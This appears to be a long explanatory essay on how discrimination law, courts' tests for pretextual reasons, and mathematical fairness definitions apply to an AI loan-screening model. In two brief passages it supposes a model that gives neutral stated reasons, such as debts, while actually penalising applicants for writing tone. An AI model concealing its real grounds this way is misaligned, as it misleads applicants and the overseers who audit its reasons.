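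Wachter nevertheless wants the law to protect them. Her argument starts from what she takes to be the shared aim of different theories of equality, which is to secure people's basic freedoms and their access to goods and services, so that they can direct their own lives. Someone who knows that a university admits students by their grades can study harder. Someone whom a model rejects for an unknown combination of signals can do nothing. The criterion works as if it were immutable, even if each signal is trivial to change. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability" and traces it to five features of algorithmic groups:

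- the criteria are opaque
- their boundaries are vague
- they are unstable over time
- people join the group involuntarily and without seeing it
- society has no concept for it.

She adds that disclosure alone would not help people who still had no control over the criterion.

The theory explains what is wrong with the plumber's situation better than Foran's does, because the plumber could have written "I am requesting $8,000" if he had known that the wording mattered. But adopting the theory would be a large change to discrimination law. Nearly every credit score that a machine has learned from hundreds of variables is somewhat opaque and unstable, so the theory could turn a law against particular kinds of unfairness into a general standard for automated decisions. Foran would resist that. He accepts that rejecting people for their hair colour is arbitrary and may seriously harm them, but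 holds that arbitrary treatment by a private company is unlawful discrimination only if it is connected to attitudes that some people are inferior.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider how statutes should be designed and conclude that an open-ended list of grounds suits algorithmic decisions best. A person could challenge a criterion such as car brand or postcode without first proving that it harms an ethnic group, and a court could compare the criterion with the listed examples to decide how strong a justification to require. They would also leave the set of possible justifications open, since no legislature could foresee every legitimate use of software, from pricing to medical diagnosis. An organisation would have to show that its distinction served a legitimate aim, was necessary for that aim, and did not impose a disproportionate burden. They admit that this would give companies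 less certainty. It would also require new national laws that apply to private companies, because of the limits on Articles 14 and 21.

### One browser, several answers

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of an online shop that charges users of a certain web browser more because they are less attentive to prices. Suppose the lender's model is less likely to approve applicants who use that browser. Suppose also that the browser's users match the general population in race, sex, age and religion, so that the browser is not a proxy for any of these. The table assumes that each law applies to the lender, though some do not.

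| Test | Does browser use count? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| EU equality directives | No | It is not on the list and has no link to a listed ground |
| Article 14 after *Clift* | Possibly | Users are identifiable, but a court may doubt that a browser is a personal characteristic |
| *Corbiere* | No | People can switch browsers without any cost to their identity |
| *Harksen* | Probably not | The choice of a browser has little to do with dignity |
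| South Africa's Equality Act | Depends on the effects | The claimant must show systemic disadvantage or a comparable harm |
| Moral irrelevance plus social salience | No | The browser is morally irrelevant, but nobody looks down on its users |
| Artificial immutability | Probably yes | Applicants do not know that the browser matters |

Some of these answers change if the browser comes preinstalled on cheap phones and most of its users are poor. The South African Act then becomes the claimant's best option because of the ruling on poverty. Article 14 also becomes more promising, since it lists property and social origin, and European institutions have accepted that social origin can cover poverty. The EU directives still don't help the claimant. Custers (2023) compared national constitutions in *Reconsidering discrimination grounds in the data economy* and found that about half of EU member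 states list wealth or social status as a prohibited ground. Under *Corbiere* the claimant would probably have to argue about poverty instead of browsers, and Foran's test would depend on how people regard the poor.

The answer under artificial immutability is less certain than it seems. If the lender published the rule, most applicants could switch browsers in a few minutes and would then have the control that Wachter wants for them. Her theory fits better if the model combines the browser with typing speed and the time of day. No applicant could plan around that combination, but a court applying Article 14 might struggle to describe the group except as the people the model refused.

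Even a court that accepted browser use as a ground might rule for the lender. Browser use would lie in the outermost of Lord Walker's circles, so decent evidence that it predicted default might be enough to justify using it. The same evidence would do much less to justify a criterion near the centre.

### The Finnish credit case

One tribunal has applied an open-ended list to a credit-scoring system. In July 2015 a Finnish man tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. The company had scored him by his sex, first language, age and place of residence, using statistics about how other people in those categories had paid. It had not examined his income or his own record of paying debts. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers.

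Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which ruled in March 2018 that the company had discriminated against him on several grounds together. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal ordered the company to stop the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. It did not accept statistics about other people as a substitute for assessing the man's own finances.

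Finnish law already covered sex, language and age. The Non-Discrimination Act does not list place of residence, so it could count only under the list's closing words, "other personal characteristics". The Canadian judges in *Corbiere* would probably not have accepted it as a ground, since the man's home had no special connection with his identity.

The decision is good evidence that a credit model can breach a law with an open-ended list of grounds. It is weaker evidence that residence alone would count, because the scoring formula also used three established grounds and the tribunal did not need residence to find against the company. A lender that used only postcodes could argue that the ruling does not cover it. The decision also does not show how the tribunal would treat a criterion such as tone or browser, which describes what a person did on one occasion.

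### Using the tests before a model is released

To test a model before release, a developer needs to know which grounds are forbidden, but courts decide this only after someone brings a case. Kaltoft waited four years after his dismissal for the Court of Justice to rule that obesity was not on the list. The Finnish applicant waited more than two and a half years. Legislatures can be even slower. Custers notes that Portugal added sexual orientation to its constitution in 2004, Sweden in 2011 and the Netherlands in 2023. A developer may replace a model several times while a single case goes through the courts.

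The rulings also give a developer little guidance on criteria that no court has considered. *Clift* settled that a long fixed prison sentence is a status but left open whether informal writing is one, and a lender's lawyers could find support for either answer in the British cases. A developer could copy one of the tests into a model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore any characteristic that people can change only at unacceptable cost to their identity. The model would then have to make, for every application, the kind of judgement on which the House of Lords and the Strasbourg court disagreed.

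Each of these cases began with a person who knew or suspected what had counted against them. Clift could read the 15-year threshold in the legislation. The Finnish ombudsman could examine the company's scoring categories, which people had chosen and named. Courts can infer a hidden reason from circumstantial evidence, but a claimant must first have some reason to look. The plumber receives only a refusal. As Wachter points out, people often do not know that they belong to an algorithmic group, and the group may exist only briefly. By the time someone discovered that the browser mattered, the lender might have retrained the model, which might then rely on something else.

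## How courts test whether a decision rested on a bad reason or none

Courts often have to judge a decision when only the person who made it knows the real reason. A prosecutor who removes a Black juror will give a reason other than race, and government lawyers can usually find a respectable reason for what a minister wanted to do anyway. Judges have developed several methods for checking such explanations. Most come from cases about public bodies, so the plumber could not rely on them against a private lender, but someone testing an AI can use the same methods.

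### Four ways for an agency to fail

American federal law tells judges to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious" and gives no list of arbitrary reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm* ruling of 1983 is the usual authority on what the words mean. The federal road safety agency had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It withdrew the requirement in 1981 because manufacturers planned to install belts that drivers could easily detach. The insurance company State Farm challenged the withdrawal. The justices said that an agency's decision would normally be arbitrary if:

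- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider
- it ignored an important aspect of the problem altogether
- its explanation contradicted the evidence in front of it
- its explanation was too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

The first kind of failure is deciding for a wrong reason, and the other three amount to having no adequate reason. The road safety agency had itself said that airbags worked. It could have dealt with detachable belts by requiring airbags alone, but the U.S. Supreme Court found that it had not discussed this option at all in its explanation. Lawyers defending the withdrawal offered other reasons, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the justices refused to consider reasons the agency had not given when it made the decision.

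This kind of review is deferential. Surveys had found that seatbelt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts, and the justices let the agency decide whether the finding applied to drivers in general. They also accepted that an agency doesn't have to discuss every conceivable alternative. Judges may also disagree about which factors are legitimate. Justice William Rehnquist, whose partial dissent Pierce (2026) discusses, thought a change of administration was a reasonable ground for an agency to reassess its rules.

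### Irrelevant considerations in English law

English judges have a similar rule, and they infer which reasons are irrelevant from the purpose of the power being used. In the *Wednesbury* case (1948), Lord Greene gave the example of a teacher dismissed for having red hair. A statute that lets a council dismiss teachers does not need to rule out hair colour as a reason, because hair colour has nothing to do with why the council has that power.

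A harder case arose after two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in 1993. The Home Secretary set their minimum term at 15 years after receiving petitions and thousands of coupons cut from a newspaper. No statute required him to disregard these. In 1997 the House of Lords quashed the decision, holding that he was doing much the same job as a sentencing judge, who may not give weight to a public campaign about a particular defendant.

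In *Fewings* (1995), a case about a council's ban on deer hunting, Lord Justice Simon Brown divided considerations into those a decision-maker must take into account, those it must not, and those it may choose to. Developers' lists of forbidden grounds leave out the third category. The lender could put repayment history in the "must" category and religion in the "must not" category, then argue openly about whether tone belongs in the optional one.

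The purpose of a power cannot replace a list of forbidden grounds, because religion would be relevant to a loan wherever it predicted default. English courts also leave the weight of a relevant factor to the decision-maker, so if tone is relevant, the lender could give it great weight. Since 2015, judges have generally had to refuse a remedy when the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the error, so a bad reason can go uncorrected, as it can under the but-for test.

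### The census question

An invented explanation can pass the *State Farm* test, which checks whether an explanation is adequate. In March 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. His stated reason was that the Department of Justice wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court first held that the evidence supported the Secretary of Commerce's decision to add a citizenship question to the census. Without the question, the Census Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people; with it, 13.8 million. The bureau still preferred to rely on existing records, but the choice belonged to the Secretary. The Court nevertheless sent the decision back to the agency because the Secretary's stated reason, enforcing the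 Voting Rights Act, "seems to have been contrived".

The evidence for this was a mismatch between the explanation and the history of the decision:

- The Secretary began working on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record connected this work with voting rights.
- The department's policy director did not know why the Secretary wanted the question but set out to "find the best rationale".
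- The director first approached two other government offices, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act.
- The Department of Justice showed interest only after the Secretary contacted the Attorney General, and its letter of request drew heavily on text from Commerce staff.
- It then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

The Court found nothing improper in any single step. It reached its conclusion by reading the steps together, which it could do only because the challengers had obtained more than 12,000 pages of internal papers. Judges normally look only at the official explanation and record, and they need strong signs of bad faith before they go further. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting on this point, wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision merely because it doubted the stated reason, and warned that political opponents would now routinely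 allege pretext. The majority also said that an agency's unstated reasons do not invalidate a genuine stated one. This ruling would therefore not invalidate a lender's refusal of the plumber if its model relied on both debt and tone but mentioned only debt.

A tester's equivalent of the 12,000 pages would be earlier drafts of the screening instructions, discarded versions of the model, and messages in which staff ask for a justification. A tester could learn from these that the lender had invented a reason, but would learn much less about a reason the model had invented, and researchers have had to run experiments to find models that give neutral explanations for biased decisions.

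### A class of one

Americans can also challenge a decision as arbitrary because it is inconsistent, but only in some settings. Grace Olech and her husband asked the village of Willowbrook to connect their property to the water supply. The village demanded an easement, or right to use their land, over a 33-foot strip, although it asked other owners for only 15 feet. It relented after three months. Olech sued, blaming the demand on resentment over an earlier lawsuit that she and her neighbours had won.

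In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Grace Olech to sue as a "class of one". Such a claimant has to show that officials intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position and had no rational basis for doing so. She does not have to belong to a disadvantaged group, and Olech did not have to prove her allegation that officials resented her. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but worried that without some element of ill will, every mistaken zoning decision could become a constitutional case.

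The U.S. Supreme Court limited the theory eight years later in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). Anup Engquist, a food standards specialist, lost her job at the department in a reorganisation. A jury rejected her claims of race, sex and national origin discrimination, but found that a manager and a co-worker had treated her differently from similar employees for "arbitrary, vindictive or malicious reasons". The majority held that public employees cannot bring this second kind of claim.

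Chief Justice John Roberts said that Olech could point to a clear standard, 15 feet, and a measurable departure from it. Personnel decisions depend on many subjective judgements that are hard to put into words, so some unequal treatment of similar people is a normal result of discretion. Roberts compared these decisions to those of a police officer who can stop only one of many speeding drivers on a busy road. The driver who gets the ticket has no claim for being singled out, unless the officer chose by race or sex. Roberts also feared that courts would have to sort through a large number of employee grievances. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for three dissenters, replied that Oregon had offered no explanation at all, rather than exercising discretion badly.

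The difference between the two cases is another reason for the lender to use a list of permitted reasons, which sets a standard as clear as the 15-foot standard in Olech. If the policy instead asks the model to form an overall impression of each applicant, the lender can argue that two files with the same figures were not really alike.

### Hidden motives in jury selection

American judges have had more practice at detecting hidden reasons in jury selection than in almost any other field. Lawyers may use a limited number of peremptory challenges, or "strikes", to remove potential jurors without giving a reason. Prosecutors long used them to keep Black people off juries, and defendants could object only by proving a pattern over many trials.

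In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court let a defendant rely on the prosecutor's strikes of jurors in a single trial and set out three steps. First, the defendant points to circumstances that suggest a racial motive. The prosecutor must then give a race-neutral reason. Finally, the judge decides whether the strike was purposeful discrimination. The burden of proving discrimination stays with the defendant throughout.

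The second step became very easy to pass. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a Missouri prosecutor said he had struck a Black man from the jury because of his long, unkempt hair, moustache and beard. The Supreme Court held that the explanation at this step need not be persuasive or even plausible, as long as it is not racial on its face. A judge can still reject an absurd reason at the third step, but only by deciding that the prosecutor is not telling the truth. Prosecutors could also prepare explanations, and a training handout for district attorneys in North Carolina listed ready-made ones, including body language and attitude.

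Arizona's appellate courts found *Batson* errors in only 4.4 percent of cases, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Jury Selection Changes in Arizona Lead to More Representative Juries*. That low rate doesn't show that discrimination was rare, because the same analysis found that prosecutors in Maricopa County removed Black potential jurors at a rate 40 percent above their share of the jury pool. In California, researchers at Berkeley Law reviewed more than 700 cases and found that prosecutors had struck a Black juror in over 70 percent of them, although one of the researchers told Law360 that the sample was somewhat skewed because reliable data came only from appeals.

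Comparing jurors has been more effective than assessing explanations by themselves. If a prosecutor removes a Black juror for having a relative in prison but keeps a white juror who also has one, the stated reason becomes hard to believe. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the Supreme Court added that the two jurors do not have to match in every respect. Courts can also compare the questions prosecutors asked each juror. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers, a Black man, six times for the same murders, and over those trials prosecutors struck 41 of the 42 Black potential jurors they could have struck. At the sixth trial, they asked the five Black people they removed a total of 145 questions and asked the eleven white people who served a total of 12. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2019, but few defendants have evidence from six trials to draw on.

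Even a good comparison does little under *Batson* if the prosecutor sincerely believes the neutral reason. *Battling Batson* (Shahar, 2023) opens with Justice Thurgood Marshall's warning that unconscious racism may lead a prosecutor to see a Black juror as "sullen" when a white juror who behaved identically would not have seemed so. The neutral reason may also be a proxy for race. A judge in a case before the Connecticut Court of Appeals (2017) complained that prosecutors could remove people for beliefs that were widespread in their communities and came from experience. If many Black residents distrust the police because of how officers have treated them, a prosecutor can sincerely strike people for distrust and still remove most of the Black jurors.

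### Explanations presumed invalid

Several states no longer try to establish why a lawyer struck a juror. Under General Rule 37, which the Washington Supreme Court adopted in 2018, a judge must refuse a strike if an objective observer "could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in it (Washington Courts, *GR 37 Jury Selection*). The judge need not find purposeful discrimination, and the rule assumes this observer knows that unconscious and institutional biases have kept people off juries. According to the commentary on a 2016 draft, published by Washington Courts, it was irrelevant whether anyone could prove that race had actually motivated the strike.

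The rule also presumes some explanations invalid because lawyers in the state have used them to discriminate. These are prior contact with the police, distrust of the police or a belief that they engage in racial profiling, a close relationship with people who have been stopped, arrested or convicted, living in a high-crime neighbourhood, having a child outside marriage, receiving state benefits, and not being a native English speaker. A lawyer who intends to say that a juror was inattentive or gave confused answers must warn the court in time for others to check, and the reason is invalid if neither the judge nor opposing counsel confirms the behaviour.

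California followed with a law that applied first to criminal trials and, from January 2026, to civil trials (Appellate Defenders, Inc., *New Law Redefines Peremptory Challenge Procedures AB 3070 To Eradicate Implicit Bias*, 2021). The California Code of Civil Procedure's *Section 231.7* (2024) protects more traits than the Washington rule, including gender, sexual orientation and religious affiliation. It presumes 13 reasons for removing a juror to be invalid, including the juror's clothing, unemployment and ability to speak another language. The judge must uphold an objection if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable person would see a protected trait as a factor, which means more than a mere possibility but less than an even chance.

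In California, a lawyer who relies on a listed reason has to show by clear and convincing evidence that a reasonable person would see the reason as unrelated to any protected trait and that it bears on the juror's ability to be fair. The judge may consider only the reasons the lawyer gave and may not supply better ones, much as in *State Farm*. Under the last item on the list, a reason is presumed invalid if it applies equally to a juror who is outside the struck juror's group and whom the lawyer did not strike, even if the two jurors have nothing else in common.

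Both states therefore combine a closed list of protected traits with a list of suspected proxies. *State v. Hogan*, a Washington murder case decided in June 2026, involved both lists. The prosecutor had struck a white juror, known as juror 40, partly for expressing significant concerns about racism in the criminal justice system. Defence counsel cited General Rule 37 but argued about the juror's supposed gender identity, which the rule does not cover. Justice Gordon McCloud (2026) wrote for the court that the prosecutor's reason was presumptively invalid but that the presumption could be rebutted. The court disregarded the prosecutor's unverified remarks about the juror's demeanour, considered the questions asked of the whole panel, and concluded that an objective observer could not see the juror's race as a factor. Three people who served on the jury had also reported strong opinions about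 law enforcement.

When Washington adopted the rule, Justice Barbara Madsen objected that its lists were both overinclusive and underinclusive (Washington State Register, *WSR 18-09-035*, 2018). The objection is reasonable. A prosecutor whose case depends on one police officer's testimony has an honest reason to avoid jurors who distrust the police, and a lawyer who wants to discriminate can look for an unlisted proxy. *CA AB3039*, a bill introduced in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session, would have removed jurors' views on law enforcement from that state's list.

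Evidence about effects is limited. Mestre (2023), in a summary of a student thesis, compared criminal trials in King County, which includes Seattle, before and after the Washington rule. In trials of minority defendants, the average minority share of juries rose by 13.8 percentage points and the conviction rate fell by 9.5 points. The fall in the conviction rate was not statistically significant, and neither was its difference of about one point from the change in Maricopa County, Arizona.

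These results call for caution, partly because the study covers 2016 to 2022 and the pandemic disrupted jury trials in the later years. Mestre also wrongly describes the rule as a limit on the number of strikes. Maricopa County was a poor comparison by the end, because Arizona abolished peremptory strikes on 1 January 2022, as *The End of Batson* (Frampton and Osowski, 2024) reports. Better studies would need data on who was struck, but only 19 states collect data on potential jurors' race, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *States' Failure to Collect Juror Race Information Contributes to Whitewashed Jury Box*. The lender has a similar problem, since federal rules generally prevent it from asking loan applicants about their race or religion.

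### Two rulings on automated scores

Judges have applied some of the same ideas to software. An Idaho state programme pays for care that helps adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. Officials calculated each person's budget with a formula, and after they changed their method in 2011, many budgets fell sharply. When people asked why, the state at first said the formula was a trade secret.

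The resulting lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, forced the state to disclose the formula. Its developers had started with a limited set of past records and thrown out about two-thirds of them because of errors and gaps. In 2016 a federal judge, Lynn Winmill, ruled that the formula set arbitrary budgets for many participants, with no sound basis in their needs. Nobody had to show that the formula relied on a forbidden trait, because the arbitrary budgets violated the participants' constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before a government takes away a benefit.

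Teachers in Houston could not examine the calculation in the same way. Their school district rated them partly by a statistical estimate of how much they had raised their pupils' test scores, and used low ratings as grounds for dismissal. A private company, SAS, produced the estimates and kept its equations and source code secret. The district did not check the results. Because the software calculated the teachers' estimates together, an error in one could affect all the others.

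In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers to take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify scores the district could use to dismiss them. He rejected their other argument, that the scores were too unreliable to be rational, because the Constitution allows a government to use a crude measure as long as it could reasonably believe the measure serves its purpose. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

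The teachers did better by arguing that they could not check the scores than by arguing that the scores were bad. Winning that argument does not establish whether a score is accurate or fair, and due process binds only governments. But federal credit law requires a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons, though in some cases only on request. The plumber could therefore get a stated reason from the lender, but not the means to check it.

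### Where disparate impact stands

A disparate-impact claim does not require proof of the reason for a decision. In an employment case, the claimant first identifies a practice, such as a written test, that causes unequal results. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proposing an alternative that would serve the employer equally well and produce less unequal results. The Supreme Court accepted such claims in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the employment statute, Title VII, in 1991.

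The federal government has since turned against this approach. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025 the Department of Justice removed the concept from its rules for organisations that receive its funding, and in April 2026 the CFPB did the same with its credit rule.

None of these measures repealed a statute. Title VII still provides for disparate-impact claims, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act does too. Job applicants and people refused a mortgage can therefore still sue over a screening model's unequal results. Someone who wants to borrow $8,000 for a van is in a weaker position, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act governs the loan and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that Act covers disparate impact. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's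 reading of a statute, so a court could reject the CFPB's interpretation, as the two groups of challengers hope. Some states also allow disparate-impact claims under their own laws, and New Jersey adopted detailed rules on them in December 2025.

While the CFPB rule stands, evidence of why a lender actually refused credit matters more to borrowers than it did when unequal results could be enough to support a claim.

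### Using the courts' methods on a model

The lender's tester could begin with comparators from the lender's own files. For each informal applicant the model refused, the tester looks for a formal applicant it approved with the same or worse figures. Real files rarely match exactly, and the lender can point to many differences in the notes. California's approach would be to disregard these differences and make the lender justify the refusal. This would catch more refusals made for bad reasons, but it would also flag some made for good reasons.

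The tester could also require the model to record its reasons with each decision and reject any offered later. If the model cited only an unclear loan purpose when it refused the plumber, the lender could not later defend the refusal by pointing to debts. This rule stops people from justifying a decision with new reasons afterwards, but it does not catch an explanation that was false from the start. A reviewer who asks only whether the recorded reason is sensible would probably have approved the census question.

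Courts also need a rule for who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under *Batson*, the person who objects to the strike loses, while under California's presumptions, the lawyer who made it does. A developer should choose between these rules before testing begins. If a review of 1,000 files gives weak evidence that tone affected decisions, the model passes under the *Batson* rule and fails under California's.

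A list of presumptively invalid reasons for lending decisions might include informal writing, postcode, mistakes in English and the type of phone an applicant uses. The lender could rebut the presumption by showing that the detail predicts repayment and is not a proxy for a protected trait. The lender can use such a list without a theory of the model's motives, and can extend it whenever a new proxy turns up. But the list applies only to the reasons the model gives, so a model that has learned which explanations fail could keep marking applicants down for tone while citing their debts.

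## Mathematical definitions of fairness that need no list of groups

Computer scientists have worked on definitions of fairness that depend only on a model's decisions or predictions, not on the reasons it gives. Some are meant to work without a list of groups. Each uses a substitute, such as a measure of how similar two people are, a class of groups that an algorithm can search, or a minimum group size. Somebody still has to choose the substitute, and that choice determines whether the informal loan applicant gets any protection.

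In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) set out to improve on statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates for listed groups. They showed how a firm can satisfy it in bad faith. A firm that expects an audit of its interviews can invite enough minority candidates but deliberately choose weak ones, and later cite their failure as grounds for not hiring from that minority.

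### Similar people, similar decisions

Dwork and colleagues proposed instead that any two people who are similar for the purposes of a task should get similar decisions. This is individual fairness, and its formula is:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, and M(x) gives the probabilities that the model approves or refuses x. D measures how far apart the two applicants' probabilities are, and d measures how different the applicants themselves are, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the gap between the two approval probabilities.

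Suppose the lender runs a formal and an informal application with identical figures through the model 100 times each. The model approves the formal one 90 times and the informal one 55 times, so D is about 0.35. The model is unfair if the lender has set d at 0.05 for this pair because only the tone differs, but it passes if the lender thinks tone is strong evidence about a borrower and has set d at 0.4.

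A model that approves every applicant with probability 0.6 always passes, since D is then 0 for every pair. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat fairness as a constraint and let the lender choose the model that costs it least among those that satisfy the constraint. The constraint also rules out sharp cut-offs. If d is 0.01 for two applicants on either side of a threshold, the lender cannot always approve one and always refuse the other, so the probability of approval has to rise gradually. Some refusals are then arbitrary, in that they come down to chance and not to a reason, although similar applicants get similar odds.

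Dwork and colleagues call the choice of d one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want d to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They point out that lenders already use something like it when they rely on credit scores.

Even a reasonable d can leave a group unprotected, as Dwork and colleagues show with an example of loan advertising. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority, and d separates people with low credit scores from people with high ones. The low-score group contains 90 members of the minority and 90 other people. If a hostile lender shows everyone in that group an advert designed to drive customers away, it treats similar people alike but loses 90 percent of the minority and only 10 percent of everyone else. Dwork and colleagues suggest also requiring statistical parity,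 which means naming the minority.

### Learning the measure from people

If nobody can write d down, people might still supply it through their judgements, but this is difficult. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of deciding how far apart two job applicants are if both have a year's experience but one has a bachelor's degree and the other a master's. It concludes that individual fairness is unsuitable wherever no trustworthy measure exists.

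Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, worked out how to approximate d by asking a human arbiter a limited number of questions, assuming the arbiter knows the field and has no explicit biases. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) tried several learning algorithms on human judgements of defendants' risk of reoffending. Other methods require only an "oracle" that recognises an unfair pair, without a measure, though *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) observes that they can be seen as learning a measure and enforcing it at the same time.

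A thousand applicants make 499,500 pairs, so experts can judge only a small sample. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) states that no such sample can guarantee fairness for every pair. A more basic problem is that the experts' opinions become the standard. A loan officer with no explicit bias may still think "old one's dead lol" comes from a different sort of borrower, and the learned metric d will then permit the refusal.

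D, the distance between outputs, is easy to compute for approvals but hard for a language model's longer outputs, such as a page of financial advice. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) notes that the usual group measures apply to numerical outputs and do not suit long text, and that researchers have not agreed on how large a difference to tolerate. It proposes measuring how similar two texts are in meaning, but someone also has to choose that measure.

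Recent work on language models has mostly simplified the definition. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) puts the fairness constraint into the prompt and tells the model to reason like an algorithm that must obey it. The model may not follow this instruction, so the lender would still have to measure D. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tests only counterfactual pairs for a named sensitive attribute. In the formula, d is 0 for those pairs and other pairs are unconstrained. This makes testing practical, but it again requires a list of sensitive attributes.

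### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

A second approach keeps the statistics about groups but checks far more groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) begins with the example of a lender with 400 applicants, 100 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The lender's model approves all the Black men and all the white women but nobody else. Half of each race and half of each sex get loans, so an auditor who checks race and sex separately finds nothing wrong, even though the model rejected every Black woman.

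The researchers could not simply require parity for every conceivable subgroup. Any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the group consisting of the people it got wrong. They therefore fix a class of groups in advance and require, for each group g in the class:

(share of the population in g) × (gap between g's approval rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

For the Black women this product is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. The lender chooses the tolerance γ, and the choice matters a good deal to small groups. If a religious community makes up 1 percent of applicants and never gets a loan, its product is only 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, which would be within the tolerance if γ were 0.01.

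Even if an auditor defines groups only by which traits a person must have, eighteen yes-or-no traits give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, groups. Collecting enough data to check them all is feasible, but checking them one at a time soon becomes too slow as traits are added. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for an unfairly treated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts a yes-or-no label better than guessing when some rule in a given class does.

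An auditor can therefore train a second model to predict the lender's decisions from protected traits alone. In the example, the rule "refused if a Black woman, otherwise approved" is right for 75 percent of applicants, 25 percentage points better than chance. By the proof, a rule this accurate identifies a group whose product is at least half of 0.25, or 0.125, which is exactly the product for Black women.

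Because of this equivalence, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can solve the search on all data, even for groups as simple as "Black and female and over 60". In practice, ordinary methods such as regression often work. Kearns and colleagues used them in a game between a Learner, which proposes a model, and an Auditor, which finds the worst-treated group and penalises the Learner for it. On a dataset with 18 protected attributes, this produced models that roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large class of groups and remained useful as predictors. But these methods can miss an unfairly treated group, so an audit that finds none does not prove that none exists.

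Checks on single traits miss real problems. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Kearns and colleagues later found that common methods for making models fair often satisfied the requirement for each trait while violating it for combinations. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most earlier studies of language models examined one sensitive attribute at a time, and that few checked whether a model answers consistently when asked again. It tests combinations of attributes and also checks consistency.

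Subgroup auditing still depends on a list, because its groups are combinations of protected traits that somebody has already named. Informal writers are not one of these groups, so they benefit only if they are mostly the same people as one of them, such as young men of one religion.

### Correcting predictions for every group in a class

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, let the groups depend on any information the model has, protected or not. Their definitions apply to predicted probabilities, such as the chance that someone repays a loan. The weaker one, now usually known as multiaccuracy, requires that for every group S in a class C:

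| average over S of (predicted probability − true probability) | ≤ α

If the model gives informal writers an average repayment probability of 0.70 and 85 percent of them repay, the error is 0.15, so the model fails for any α below 0.15.

A model can be right on average for S and still be wrong about the people in it. Suppose everyone in S has an even chance of repaying, but the model gives half of them a probability of 1 and the other half 0. The average is right, but the model has invented a distinction between people who are equally likely to repay. Multicalibration excludes this by also requiring accuracy at each predicted value, so that about 80 percent of the people in S whom the model rates at 0.8 repay. This must hold for every group in C, so a model that gives 0.5 to everyone in S fails if C contains a subgroup of S whose members always repay.

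An algorithm audits for multiaccuracy by comparing the average prediction with the average outcome in each group in C. It repairs a failure by shifting the whole group's predictions by the size of the error, here raising every informal writer's prediction by 0.15, up to a maximum of 1. This may create an error in an overlapping group, so the audit starts again. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the process ends, because each repair brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount. For multicalibration, the algorithm does the same within each band of predicted values. These repairs reduce accuracy very little, if at all, and can improve it, so a lender has a commercial motive to make them.

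Going through C group by group takes too long if C is large. In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) instead trained a simple auditing model to predict the original model's errors, and used the patterns it found to correct them. They tried this on software that classifies people's sex from photographs. On a test set balanced by sex and skin tone, the software misclassified 39.8 percent of dark-skinned women. The corrections cut this to 12.5 percent, although the auditing model had no skin colour labels. The test set contained only about 90 dark-skinned women. The error rate for dark-skinned men rose from 1.0 to 2.9 percent, or about two more men misclassified.

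The result also depended on how the photographs were represented in the auditing model's input. The error rate for dark-skinned women fell to the 12.5 percent just mentioned when the model received a general-purpose summary of each image, but only to 17.0 percent when it received features from the second-to-last layer of the original software. An auditor is unlikely to find a group defined by a difference between people that the features barely record.

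A group outside C has no protection. Suppose C contains groups defined by age and postcode, and in each group 10 percent of the applicants at every predicted value write informally. The model rates informal writers 18 points too low and everyone else 2 points too high. The errors cancel in each group, since 0.1 × 18 equals 0.9 × 2, so the model passes with a perfect score.

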